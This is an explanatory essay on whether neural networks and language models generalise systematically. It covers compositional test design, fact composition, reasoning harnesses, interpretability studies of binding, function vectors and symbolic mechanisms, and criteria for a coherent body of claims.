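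Large datasets do not guarantee such variety. Uselis and colleagues found that many plausible adjective-noun pairs, such as "melted apple", are rare or absent in LAION-400M, a collection of captioned pictures from the web. Image models pretrained on large datasets did better on unseen combinations than networks trained from scratch, but they too improved when the examples for the new task were more varied.

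So special training episodes are unnecessary, at least in controlled settings. Goodale and Mascarenhas could repeat their complaint about MLC, since the same kind of network has gaps in its abilities if its training data lack certain combinations. Chalmers's standard, that systematicity develops reliably in a normal environment, is easier to meet, because ordinary text uses most common words in many combinations. If systematicity comes from that variety, the network and its environment together explain it, and it should be weaker for rare words and unusual subjects.

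### New instructions with old results

A new combination of familiar operations may not require a network to do anything new. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply sequences of operations to strings of letters, such as sorting the letters or returning the most frequent one. Sorting the letters and then finding the most frequent one gives the same result as doing the two operations in reverse order. A network that has learned one sequence as a single step can therefore answer the other without combining the operations.

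Pruthi and colleagues found that this explains much of the success of "direct" models, which train only on final answers. On sequences of six operations, direct models got 70% right when every test sequence had an equivalent in the training set, and 4% when none did. In another version, every operation was a random substitution of letters, so different sequences almost never had the same effect. Direct models then got none right, even on sequences of two operations.

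The effect also seems to occur in larger models. Llama 3 with 8 billion weights got much better at predicting the output of computer programs when its extra training included other programs that did the same job, and only slightly better when it did not. Real programs differ in many ways at once, so Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that equivalence accounts for the whole gain. They recommend counting a test item as new only if no training item has the same overall effect. Many of the "unseen" combinations in older tests might not count as new by this rule.

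Transformers that trained to write down the result of every operation did far better. They were almost perfect on new sequences of the same length, including those made of random substitutions. But they shared another weakness with the direct models, which was that accuracy fell when operations appeared in unfamiliar positions. For sequences of $k$ operations, Pruthi and colleagues measured the unfamiliarity by

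$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{test}}(T_j)\,\|\,P_{\text{train}}(T_j)\big),$$

where $T_j$ is the operation in position $j$. Each term is zero if the operations are equally common in that position in training and in the test, and large if the test often puts an operation where training rarely did. Hadley's levels depend on whether a word has occurred in a position at all. Here the same idea becomes a matter of degree, and accuracy declined steadily as $D_{\text{pos}}$ rose.

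### Two-step questions about facts

Language models have similar trouble with everyday facts. A model may correctly state that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, yet fail to complete "Barack's wife was born in". In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured how often a model got the combination wrong when it got both steps right separately. Their tasks included recalling facts about books and parks, giving the Spanish word for a word's opposite, and adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. The prompt had ten worked examples without intermediate steps.

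| Comparison | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion weights | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion weights | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about today's best, but the comparison between sizes is still informative. Gains shrank as models grew, and the Llama model with 405 billion weights did no better than the one with 70 billion. Even models with an excellent grasp of English sentences could know the parts and still fail to combine them.

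*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is hard for a transformer. The model looks up facts mainly in its early layers. By the time it has found "Michelle", the answer to the first step, the computation has reached later layers, which have not learned to look up Michelle's year of birth from the internal representation that the early layers produce. The paper therefore studies a transformer that runs the same layers repeatedly, so that it can use the same layers to look up both facts.

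Researchers invented a world of 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts. They trained a network on all the single facts and on many two-step questions, but kept 2,000 of the facts out of the two-step questions. The network fitted the training data after about 100,000 training steps. About 200,000 steps later, its middle layers regularly contained the right intermediate entity for two-step questions about the 2,000 reserved facts. Its final answers to these questions became reliably correct only after about a million steps. Researchers use the term grokking for improvement that comes long after a network has fitted its training data.

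A late jump in accuracy is poor evidence of what a network has learned. When He and colleagues added two-step questions that used the reserved facts in both positions, the network reached the same way of answering within 300,000 training steps. They interpret this to mean that the network had found the rule for combining facts early, for the facts with good coverage, and that longer training only extended it to the remaining facts. In another run, they added questions that used the reserved facts only in the second position. Accuracy again rose late, but this time the network did not reach the correct answers through the intermediate entity.

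Then they taught the trained networks 2,000 new facts. Suppose one of these facts is the name of Barack's doctor. A network with the right method could often say at once where Barack's doctor was born, because the question uses the new fact first and an old fact second. But if the new fact is the name of Michelle's doctor, the network could not name the doctor of Barack's wife, even though it had correctly identified his wife as Michelle. It needed another long period of training or many more examples. Fodor and Pylyshyn would expect this kind of gap from a mind without shared parts, since anyone who understands both questions and knows the facts can answer both. He and colleagues limit their conclusions to networks that reuse their layers. They think ordinary transformers fare worse, because these seem unable to combine facts even after very long training.

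### Writing the steps down

A model that first writes "Barack's wife is Michelle" avoids the problem. "Michelle" is now part of the text, so the early layers can look her up as they would any other name, and the model answers two familiar questions instead of one unfamiliar one. This probably explains much of the advantage of reasoning models in Khandelwal and Pavlick's comparison, though they caution that o4-mini and GPT-4o are proprietary and may differ in other ways.

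A network can generalize to a large family of tasks after training on a small fraction of them. In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), each task was to determine whether the number of ones in certain positions of a string was odd or even. Choosing seven positions out of 15 gives 6,435 possible tasks. A transformer that wrote out intermediate steps trained on 122 of these and was more than 95% accurate on the rest.

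Practice with written reasoning can also carry over to longer problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) describes a small language model trained by trial and error on puzzles that involve combining three or four given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. With 32 attempts per puzzle, it solved nearly 70% of puzzles with five numbers and about 40% of those with six. It also solved puzzles whose solutions had a form, such as A/B + C, that was left out of training along with all longer forms containing it.

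Long chains of reasoning remain fragile. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, a 100-step chain succeeds only 37% of the time. *LongCoT* (Motwani, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,500 problems that depend on such chains. Frontier models can manage each step by itself, but the full solutions run to tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A model may fail one of these problems because it makes a single slip or loses track of the plan, so a failure need not mean that it cannot combine the steps.

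Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, removed the dependence between steps altogether. They took questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three and put several of them into one prompt. With ten difficult science questions at a time, Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points, more than its few errors on single questions would predict. Li and colleagues traced the losses to effort. If $T(k)$ is the amount of reasoning a model writes on a question when the prompt contains $k$ of them, then roughly

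$$\frac{T(k)}{T(1)} \approx k^{-0.54},$$

so in a group of ten each question gets about 29% of its usual reasoning. The exponent is a median and varied widely between models and datasets. Questions that need long reasoning suffered most, while easy ones were unaffected.

This affects how to interpret other tests. A model that answers a question correctly when it is asked alone has the capacity to answer it, so failing the same question in a group resembles the failure of a student who rushes through an exam. The failure matters just as much to someone who relies on the answers, but asking the questions in smaller groups restores accuracy without new training.

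### Harnesses that divide the work

Current models often work inside a harness, a program that decides what text the model receives and carries out the actions it requests. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, compared several harnesses with the bare model. One of them, the Recursive Language Model (RLM), keeps a long document outside the model's input, as a variable in a programming environment. Suppose the task is to count the spam in 5,000 messages:

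1. The model looks at a few messages to see how the file is organised.
2. It writes a loop that sends 50 messages at a time to a fresh copy of the model.
3. Each copy labels its 50 messages.
4. The code adds up the results.

With 40,000 messages, the loop just runs more times. Zhang and colleagues call such a task locally in-distribution, meaning that each call to the model is of a familiar kind even though the whole task is not.

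A model with 30 billion weights was trained on short versions of six tasks and tested on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In the most extreme case, the training texts had 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and the test texts 2 to 4 million. The bare model often scored higher than the RLM on the short tasks, but its results on the long ones improved less. The RLM's scores on long tasks rose almost in step with its scores on short ones. A harness that could run code but not call copies of the model did well on tasks that code alone could solve, such as following the links of a network, but did poorly on tasks that required reading and judging each piece of text.

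The comparison does not isolate recombination. Some of the texts were too long for the bare model's input, so Zhang and colleagues had to extend its limit artificially. The bare model may have done worse partly because it could not read such long texts properly, regardless of the task.

Training also carried over to new subjects when the solution had the same structure, but much less otherwise. On eight harder benchmarks, practice on the short tasks raised the model's average in the RLM from 15.3 to 22.3, about the same as the bare model's 22.6. A newer model with 27 billion weights rose from 46.1 to 48.5. It reached 58.5 after training on artificial tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 had designed with those benchmarks in mind. With the harness, a model could reuse a way of dividing problems that it had already learned, but it needed more training to learn new ones.

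In a final experiment, Zhang and colleagues chained four tasks, each of which had to be solved before the next appeared. The trained 27-billion-parameter model solved 97.5% of these tasks when given one at a time. At that rate it should have completed about 90% of the chains, but it completed 55%. After further training, it learned to hand the remaining tasks to a new copy of itself with an empty input, and it completed 78%. Hinting that it should do this, without the further training, lowered the figure to 47%.

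### Does the systematicity belong to the network?

A classical theorist will credit the loop. It treats the eight-hundredth batch like the first because it applies a rule to a variable, which programming languages could do long before anyone connected them to a neural network. Zhang and colleagues themselves describe their harnesses as neurosymbolic. On the classical view, they have accepted the second half of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma and built a symbol system with a network inside.

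But the same symbolic machinery had opposite effects on the two models. Before any extra training, the RLM lowered the 30-billion-parameter model's average from 22.6 to 15.3 and raised the 27-billion-parameter model's from 30.5 to 46.1. A loop guarantees that every piece gets the same treatment, but whether dividing the task that way makes sense and whether the copies label the pieces correctly depend on the network.

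Written reasoning is a less clear case, because the only outside program is the one that adds each token to the text. When a model writes "Michelle" and then looks her up, a symbol is physically present and affects what happens next, which is what Fodor and McLaughlin found missing in Smolensky's networks. But the symbol is in the text, not in the network, and it helps only if the network responds to "Michelle" in much the same way whichever question led to her. The network therefore still has to supply some systematicity, though less than it would without writing.

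People also depend on paper for long multiplication, and nobody concludes that they don't understand numbers. But they don't need paper to understand that Mary loves John, which is the kind of understanding the 1988 argument was about. Much of what harnesses add is closer to productivity than to systematicity, since they let a model do more of what it can already do. Anyone who claims that "the model" generalises systematically should therefore specify whether they mean the network answering at once, with room to reason, or in a particular harness, because results for one do not carry over to the others.

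### Proofs of open problems

The most impressive examples of recombination now come from mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Three days after its release, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). This result, open since the 1970s, implies that the permanent, a quantity computed from a table of numbers, cannot be calculated with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. Both of the VP ≠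 VNP proofs also have Lean versions.

No training set contained these proofs, so combination leakage cannot explain them. A system must also keep the meaning of its terms fixed from line to line to produce them, because the checker would otherwise reject the result. The proofs show that systems built on neural networks can do more than rearrange material in ways already seen in training.

Machine-checked proofs are weaker evidence of systematicity. A checker confirms that the final proof is valid, but a system that can discard its errors may make many before producing it. Levent Alpöge also says in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he guided the approach for much of the way, so the success belongs to a person, a model and a checker together. Above all, systematicity concerns families of capacities, and one theorem is a single case. The proof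 extends to a family of related functions, but that does not show whether the model could solve other problems of similar structure.

That question is hard to test with theorems, because small changes can make a problem much harder. Many pairs of whole-number squares add up to another square, such as 9 and 16. No two positive whole-number cubes add up to another cube, but proving this is far harder than finding such squares. A mathematician who can solve the first problem but not the second has no gap in understanding. A fair test would change only what should make no difference, such as the names of the variables, the order of the premises or the other questions in the prompt. Li and colleagues' groups of questions and Zhang and colleagues' chains come close to this, because the individual tasks stayed the same. In both experiments, the models lost accuracy on tasks they could solve alone.

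## Whether systematic behaviour rests on structured internal representations

A lookup table for Evans's hundred sentences gives the same answers as a rule that combines names and predicates. Some philosophers, including W. V. O. Quine, doubted that evidence could ever show which of the two a speaker has. Russin and colleagues point out that one could in principle look for structure in the speaker's internal states, although in practice researchers have relied on further behaviour. Looking inside a neural network is practical because researchers can record every activation and change any of them.

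### What a test result permits one to conclude

Vegner and colleagues distinguish three cases, based on how well the model performed and whether the test was sound. A test is sound if only a model with the ability it tests for can pass it.

We can't learn anything about a model's representations from its success or failure on an unsound test of systematicity. SCAN's random split is one such test, since networks with no access to their own previous output still scored 100% on it. An unsound test can also be hard for reasons that have nothing to do with recombining parts, and a model may fail it for those reasons.

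If a model passes a sound test of systematic behaviour, Fodor and Pylyshyn would conclude that it has systematic representations, and anyone who accepts their argument can count the result as evidence. But connectionists dispute that systematic behaviour requires such representations, so the result cannot settle the matter by itself. Vegner and colleagues note that a model with systematic behaviour but no systematic representations would overcome Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Researchers would have to examine a model's internal states to tell whether it fits that description.

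A model that fails a sound test may lack systematic representations, or it may have them but be unable to use them. Vegner and colleagues compare this to research on whether young children understand that hidden objects continue to exist. A child who doesn't search for a hidden toy may not understand that it still exists, or may just be distracted. In a network, one component may represent a sentence correctly and a later one may introduce an error. This may explain some of the failures on COGS, since changing the notation for the answers raised scores without changing what the sentences meant.

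In practice, it is very difficult to show that a test is sound, which is another reason to examine a model's internal representations even when it does well on the test.

### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers can examine a network's internal representations by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of an input from the activations $h$ that the input produces. A linear probe computes $w \cdot h + c$ and predicts that the property is present if the result is positive. High accuracy on new inputs means that the activations contain information about the property.

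In an intervention, the researcher goes further and changes some activations, often by replacing them with those from a different input. The researcher then lets the network finish its computation and checks whether the output changes as predicted.

The lender's network can illustrate the difference. Suppose that one of its activations, $h_1$, measures how easily the applicant can afford the loan, and another, $h_2$, is 1 if the applicant lives in the city centre and 0 otherwise. The network recommends approval if

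$$r = 1 \cdot h_1 + 0 \cdot h_2 - 1$$

is positive. For a city-centre applicant with $h_1 = 1.2$, $r$ is 0.2, so the network recommends approval. A probe can read the applicant's area off $h_2$ without a single error. But changing $h_2$ to 0 leaves $r$ at 0.2, whereas lowering $h_1$ to 0.7 makes $r$ negative and turns the approval into a refusal. The area is in the activations, but the recommendation doesn't depend on it. Vegner and colleagues cite experiments in which probes even recovered properties that were only random noise in the input.

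A probe also cannot distinguish reusable parts from a lookup table. A network could have one unit for each of the sentences aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, with an activation of 1 for that sentence and 0 for the others. The activations of the first two units would then add up to 1 when the first name is "a" and to 0 otherwise. A linear probe could so identify the first name perfectly, even though no unit stands for "a" and the network treats every sentence as a whole.

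Interventions are better evidence, but they can mislead too. Changing activations may put the network in a state that no real input would produce, and a big enough disturbance will change almost any output. In a good experiment, researchers therefore predict which new answer the network will give and check that a random change of the same size does not have the same effect.

### How a language model connects Bob with Bangkok

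Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used interventions of this kind to study how models keep track of who goes with what. A typical prompt states that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and asks which city Bob lives in. The model cannot have stored the answer in its weights, because the pairing is new. According to Feng and Steinhardt, it works like this:

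1. The activations at "Alice" combine a vector for Alice with a marker for the first pair. Those at "France" combine a vector for France with a matching marker.
2. The activations at "Bob" and "Thailand" contain the markers for the second pair.
3. When the question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country whose marker matches Bob's.
4. That country is Thailand, so the answer is Bangkok.

They proposed that the markers are vectors and that the model simply adds them. If $f_E(e)$ is the vector for person $e$, $f_A(a)$ the vector for country $a$, and $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ the markers for pair $k$, the activations are

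$$f_E(e) + b_E(k) \quad \text{and} \quad f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

Adding up the vectors for the people in a sentence loses track of who loves whom, so Smolensky multiplied vectors to form tensor products. Here addition is enough, because a transformer keeps a separate vector for every token.

If the proposal is right, subtracting the average activation for countries in the first pair from the average for countries in the second should cancel out the countries and leave the difference between the markers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples. Without changing the prompt, they added it to the activations at "France" and subtracted it from those at "Thailand", so that France now had Bob's marker and Thailand had Alice's. The table shows the share of a 30-billion-weight model's answers that still matched the original pairing.

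| Change to the activations | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries swap markers | 0% | 3% |
| People swap markers | 0% | 1% |
| Both swap markers | 97% | 99% |
| Random changes of the same size to both | 97% | 100% |

A model choosing between the two cities at random would have been right about half the time. Scores near zero mean that the tested model almost always named the other person's city. Swapping both sets of markers restored the original pairing, as the proposal predicts.

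The markers also worked across tasks. With three pairs in the prompt, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the markers for people and countries with markers from other tasks. Markers from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy and markers from a task about fruit gave 80%, compared with about 30% for random vectors. Every sufficiently large model they examined in two families used this mechanism, and the interventions worked better in larger models. They also found a question-answering task on which the model bound its terms in another way, so the mechanism is not universal.

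Vegner and colleagues see a possible mechanism for systematicity here, but note that the experiment doesn't test for it. The names in a sentence like "Alice lives in France" can't sensibly swap roles, so the experiment leaves open whether the same markers would let a model distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John".

### Longer lists

Most experiments on binding used only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, examined lists of up to twenty groups in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. The accepted view was that a model retrieves an item by its group's place in the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared this with two alternatives by means of pairs of prompts such as these:

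- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They took the activations at the end of the second prompt, just before the model retrieves its answer, and put them into the same place in the first prompt. If these activations encode "the second group", the model should now answer "jam". If they encode "whatever goes with Ann", it should answer "ale". If they point directly to the word "pie", it should answer "pie", because that word also occurs in the first prompt.

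The models used all three mechanisms. Place in the list almost completely determined the answer for the first and last groups. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring groups. There the models relied more on the other two mechanisms. A formula that combined all three predicted the models' answer probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Assuming that only place mattered gave 0.44, worse than assuming every answer was equally likely.

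The three mechanisms are reusable in that they work for arbitrary names and foods, but how well they work depends on a pair's position in the list. A model could thus answer a question about Joe correctly when he comes first and wrongly when he comes tenth, even though it represents Joe in the same way both times. In that case, the model would have structured representations but fail to use them.

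### Vectors for tasks

Models can also represent the task they are given. If a prompt lists several words with their opposites and ends with a new word, the model continues with the opposite of that word. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the part of the activations that identifies the task, focusing on attention heads, the parallel attention mechanisms in each layer.

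1. They ran a model on many prompts for a task and averaged each head's output.
2. They shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer showed what the task was.
3. They replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the intact prompts, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.
4. They added up the averages of the heads with the largest effects. The sum is the function vector for the task.

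Adding this vector to the activations makes the model perform the task without any examples. Todd and colleagues tested this on six tasks, using only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. On average, a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights got 8% right when the prompt contained only a word, and 84% when the function vector was added. In a smaller model, the vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of the word 'X', it usually means", the model produced the opposite of X 68% of the time, up from 0.3% without the vector. Adding two function vectors together also produced, to some extent, a vector for the combined task.

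Function vectors affect behaviour in many contexts, but the model may not use the same vector for the same task every time. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for one concept from differently formatted prompts, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The vectors were nearly orthogonal, meaning they had almost no direction in common. Opiełka and colleagues then selected attention heads whose outputs were similar whenever the concept was the same. Vectors from these heads were less effective than function vectors when the format stayed the same, but carried over better to other formats.

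Some concepts may lack even that much stability. In a Llama model with 70 billion weights, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found stable vectors for "antonym" and "category" but none for "previous" or "next". So a vector can causally affect a model's output without being a reusable part. If a model represents "opposite" one way in open questions and another way in multiple-choice questions, its ability to answer the first kind doesn't explain its ability to answer the second.

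### Symbol-like processing in a language model

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a task in which the particular words don't matter. A prompt might contain "cup tree cup" and "lamp fish lamp", followed by "road moon". The pattern is ABA, so the next word should be "road". If the examples had followed ABB, the answer would have been "moon". The version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights was right 95% of the time when the words were chosen at random.

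Yang and colleagues identified three groups of attention heads. In early layers, some heads compare the words of each example and mark the last one as A or B. In the middle layers, other heads predict whether A or B should come next. Heads in later layers then retrieve the word that this letter stands for in the current example.

To separate roles from words, Yang and colleagues compared examples such as "cup tree cup" and "tree cup cup". Both end in "cup", but the last word is an A in one and a B in the other. Transplanting the outputs of the relevant heads from one prompt into the other shifted the model towards the answer required by the first prompt's pattern. Switching off the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to nearly zero. When they switched off the least involved heads in the same layers, they had to switch off almost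 all the heads in the model before this happened.

The heads in the first two groups respond mainly to roles, but their outputs still contain traces of the particular words. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the mechanism as approximate symbol processing, and suggest that these traces may help explain why models reason better about some subjects than others. Most heads in the middle group also produce function vectors, so it matters whether the mechanism stays the same when the prompt format changes.

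### Variables in small programs

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 38 million weights from scratch on programs of 16 assignments followed by a question. If a program contains the lines "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q" and the question is about z, the answer is 8. Other lines are distractions that don't affect the answer. After training, the network answered more than 99.9% of new programs correctly.

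To follow the 8 through the network, Wu and colleagues made a copy of the program with a different starting number. They then transplanted activations from the copy, one position and layer at a time, and noted which transplants made the network answer with the new number. In early layers, this happened at the 8 itself. In later layers, it happened at the "b" in the second line, then the "q" in the third, and finally the question. One attention head helped with both the second and the third step, which suggests that the network reuses components across steps.

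They also found 10 dimensions of the activations that carry the number and 26 that carry the variable's name. Swapping only these dimensions between programs had the predicted effect 92% of the time for numbers and 87% for names.

The mechanism worked beyond the training data. Leaving a tenth of the pairings of variables with numbers out of training hardly affected accuracy. The training programs had chains of at most four steps, but the network remained accurate on chains of up to 13, provided the answer was not in the first two lines.

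When the answer was on the first line, the network often used a shortcut instead of the general method. Early in training, it had learned to output the number on the first line, which is frequently correct because long chains tend to start there. It kept this shortcut, and the general method overrode it only where necessary. The shortcut did no harm on programs of roughly the usual length, so the near-perfect test score did not reveal that the network was using two methods, only one of them general. On programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines, accuracy fell sharply for answers on the first line and stayed high for the others.

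Wu and colleagues also trained probes to read the values of all variables from the activations at the end of each line. The best probe got only 31% of the assigned values right. The network appears to pass on the values it needs without storing a complete list in one place, but a researcher who relied on probes might have concluded that it did not keep track of variables. Probes can therefore miss a mechanism as well as suggest one that isn't there.

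### Equal scores, different mechanisms

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks on the ABA and ABB patterns and varied the training data. For each network, they computed the average difference in activations at the last word between ABA and ABB examples. They then added or subtracted this difference and recorded how often the network switched to the other pattern's answer, which they call the flip rate. A high flip rate means the network relies on a representation of the role that is independent of the word filling it.

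In one experiment, they restricted some words to a single role during training. When no words were restricted, the flip rate was 98%. When half the vocabulary appeared only as A and the other half only as B, it fell almost to zero, although accuracy on ordinary test prompts stayed close to 100%. The networks could do well on those prompts just by learning which words were As and which were Bs.

Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so that words seen only as A now appeared as B and vice versa. This test resembles Hadley's strong systematicity, which requires using a word in a position where it has never appeared. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed the test after fully restricted training, while those with much larger vocabularies passed.

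Training on too few patterns also produced a low flip rate. With 100 words and no role restrictions, networks trained on two patterns answered new prompts correctly, but their flip rate was only 5%. Training on ten patterns raised it to 95%. A low flip rate is weaker evidence than a high one, because the intervention changes only one position and a network might represent roles elsewhere. Even so, the comparison confirms that ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to the mechanism behind it.

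He and colleagues found something similar with two-step factual questions. They compared a network that used the intermediate entity with one that answered without it, and the two did about equally well on the original test. But the second network could not combine newly learned facts with old ones, while the first could when the new fact came first. Here the mechanism predicted a difference in later behaviour that the original test had not revealed.

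*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) makes the same point by comparing networks that each generate a single image. Some were trained by gradient descent and others came from an open-ended evolutionary search. Both kinds produced the same image, but their hidden units were organised very differently. The trained networks had what Kumar and colleagues call fractured entangled representations, in which a single regularity is split into unconnected pieces and features that should be independent affect one another. The evolved networks largely avoided this. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same problem, but networks that draw one picture are weak evidence for that. The experiments on binding are evidence that not everything in large models is fractured, though some of their representations could still be.

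### Missing structure and unused structure

Vegner and colleagues describe a transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Given a starting point and a destination, it had to produce a valid sequence of turns. It was excellent at predicting the next turn, but the street map implicit in its routes contained connections that could not exist. When Vafa and colleagues forced it to make detours, far fewer of its routes were valid.

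On a coherent map, a junction has the same exits whichever way the driver arrived, just as "John" must make the same contribution to every sentence in which it appears. The route model apparently did not represent junctions this consistently. Predicting the next turn does not reliably test for this consistency, because a model can predict well by learning which turns usually follow which. The detours were a better test because they took the model off its familiar routes.

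In another experiment that Vegner and colleagues summarise, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer to predict numbers that depended on combinations of hidden variables. A probe could recover the variables from the model's activations, yet the model failed on new kinds of combination. It succeeded only when the researchers added a second network that received the recovered variables directly. So the original model had the information it needed, but its later computations did not use it properly.

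*Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) is harder to interpret. Dhar and colleagues tested twelve models, of at most 14 billion weights, on inferences that depend on how an adjective combines with a noun. For example, a red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. On one of the three tests, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights scored 78 out of 100 before its developers trained it to follow instructions and 18 afterwards. But probes and similar measurements gave results above chance in all the models. Dhar and colleagues conclude that models reliably represent how the words combine but often fail to use this in their answers.

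Part of the gap may have another explanation. On the test with the small elephant, five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33, the score a model gets on an evenly balanced test by always giving the same answer. On another test, three different models scored exactly 78.49. These models were probably repeating one answer, so a large change in score may mean that a model's default answer changed, rather than its ability to combine words. The probes also had an advantage because they were trained on correct answers, while the models had to work from the prompt. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that their probes do not show whether the models use the information, and recommend interventions to find out.

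### What would meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand

To explain why a network's capacities come in families, a researcher would have to identify the states that represent the parts of an input and the operation that combines them. The researcher would then have to intervene on both to confirm that the network's answers depend on them. They would also have to show that the network uses the same states and operation across the whole family, including for reversed sentences and words it has encountered only once.

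This last requirement suggests a test. Deleting one entry from Evans's table leaves the other ninety-nine intact. In a network with a reusable part for F, disabling that part should affect all ten sentences with F and none of the other ninety. Yang and colleagues' experiment comes close to this test, because disabling a few heads destroyed the model's performance on arbitrary words. But they tested only two patterns, and disabling the components used for a whole task is less precise than disabling a single part.

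There is now strong evidence for causally effective mechanisms, at least for simple tasks, but the evidence that one mechanism covers a whole family is more limited. Feng and Steinhardt's markers carry over between tasks, but the relations they tested cannot be reversed. Wu and colleagues' variables can appear on either side of the equals sign, and the network handled pairings it had never seen. However, each variable had almost certainly occurred with other numbers, so this part of the test required only weak systematicity. Li and Webb's test with reversed roles was more demanding, but it used only three-word sequences.

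Fodor and Pylyshyn could welcome all these mechanisms as symbol systems running on networks. Yang and colleagues partly agree. They think their results support the view that abstract reasoning needs some form of symbol processing, but weaken the claim that this processing has to be built in.

Li and Webb partly explain where the mechanism comes from. They removed features of the transformer that seem suited to symbol processing, and the flip rate stayed at 90% or more. Even a plain layered network without attention reached 100%. The variety of the training data mattered much more. A Fodorian can reply that these networks don't guarantee the mechanism, since it can fail to develop when they are trained on too few examples or too few words. But in networks with small vocabularies, the lack of variety only delayed the mechanism, which developed when Li and Webb kept training the networks long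 after their accuracy had levelled off.

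## What makes a whole body of claims systematic

A network could have all the reusable parts that these experiments tested for and still give answers that don't fit together. Macrosystematicity concerns whether many answers form an orderly whole. Queloz divides it into five dimensions: consistency, coherence, comprehensiveness, principledness and parsimony.

### Six judgements about patients

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to sort patients into those who need a doctor at once and those who can wait. In one evening, it gives these six judgements (the medicine is simplified):

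1. Ana, who has chest pain, needs a doctor at once.
2. Ben, who has a sprained ankle, can wait.
3. Chloe, who is struggling to breathe, needs a doctor at once.
4. Dev, who has an itchy rash, can wait.
5. Ella, whose arm is bleeding heavily, needs a doctor at once.
6. Ana can wait.

Consistency is the absence of contradictions. Judgements 1 and 6 contradict each other, so the assistant must withdraw one of them. Consistency alone doesn't determine which, because a set in which Ana waits is as consistent as one in which she sees a doctor. Suppose the assistant withdraws judgement 6.

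The other five do not conflict, but they are as unconnected as the facts in Evans's table. Coherence requires claims to support one another. Judgement 1 gains support if the assistant adds that chest pain can be a sign of a heart attack, and that a heart attack does more damage the longer it goes untreated. Judgement 2 gains support from the claim that a sprain heals just as well after a few hours' wait. These additions provide a reason for having withdrawn judgement 6 rather than judgement 1, because nothing else in the set supports making Ana wait.

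Philosophers start from common sense, science, tradition and everyday experience. In *Philosophy as Rational Systematization*, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher says these sources always conflict somewhere. Nobody can tell in advance which beliefs will have to be given up, so he advises philosophers to keep as many as they can that fit together.

A sixth patient, Finn, is four years old and has a high fever and a stiff neck. The assistant has given no judgement about him, which makes its claims less comprehensive but no less consistent or coherent. Comprehensiveness means avoiding gaps, and what counts as a gap depends on the subject, so claims about patients should cover Finn but needn't cover broken cars. The assistant therefore adds that Finn needs a doctor at once, because he may have meningitis, which can kill within hours.

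A body of claims is principled when its particular claims fall under general ones. The assistant might adopt a rule for each complaint, such as "anyone whose only complaint is chest pain needs a doctor at once" and "anyone whose only complaint is a sprained ankle can wait". The verdict on Ana then follows from a rule that also applies to the next patient like her.

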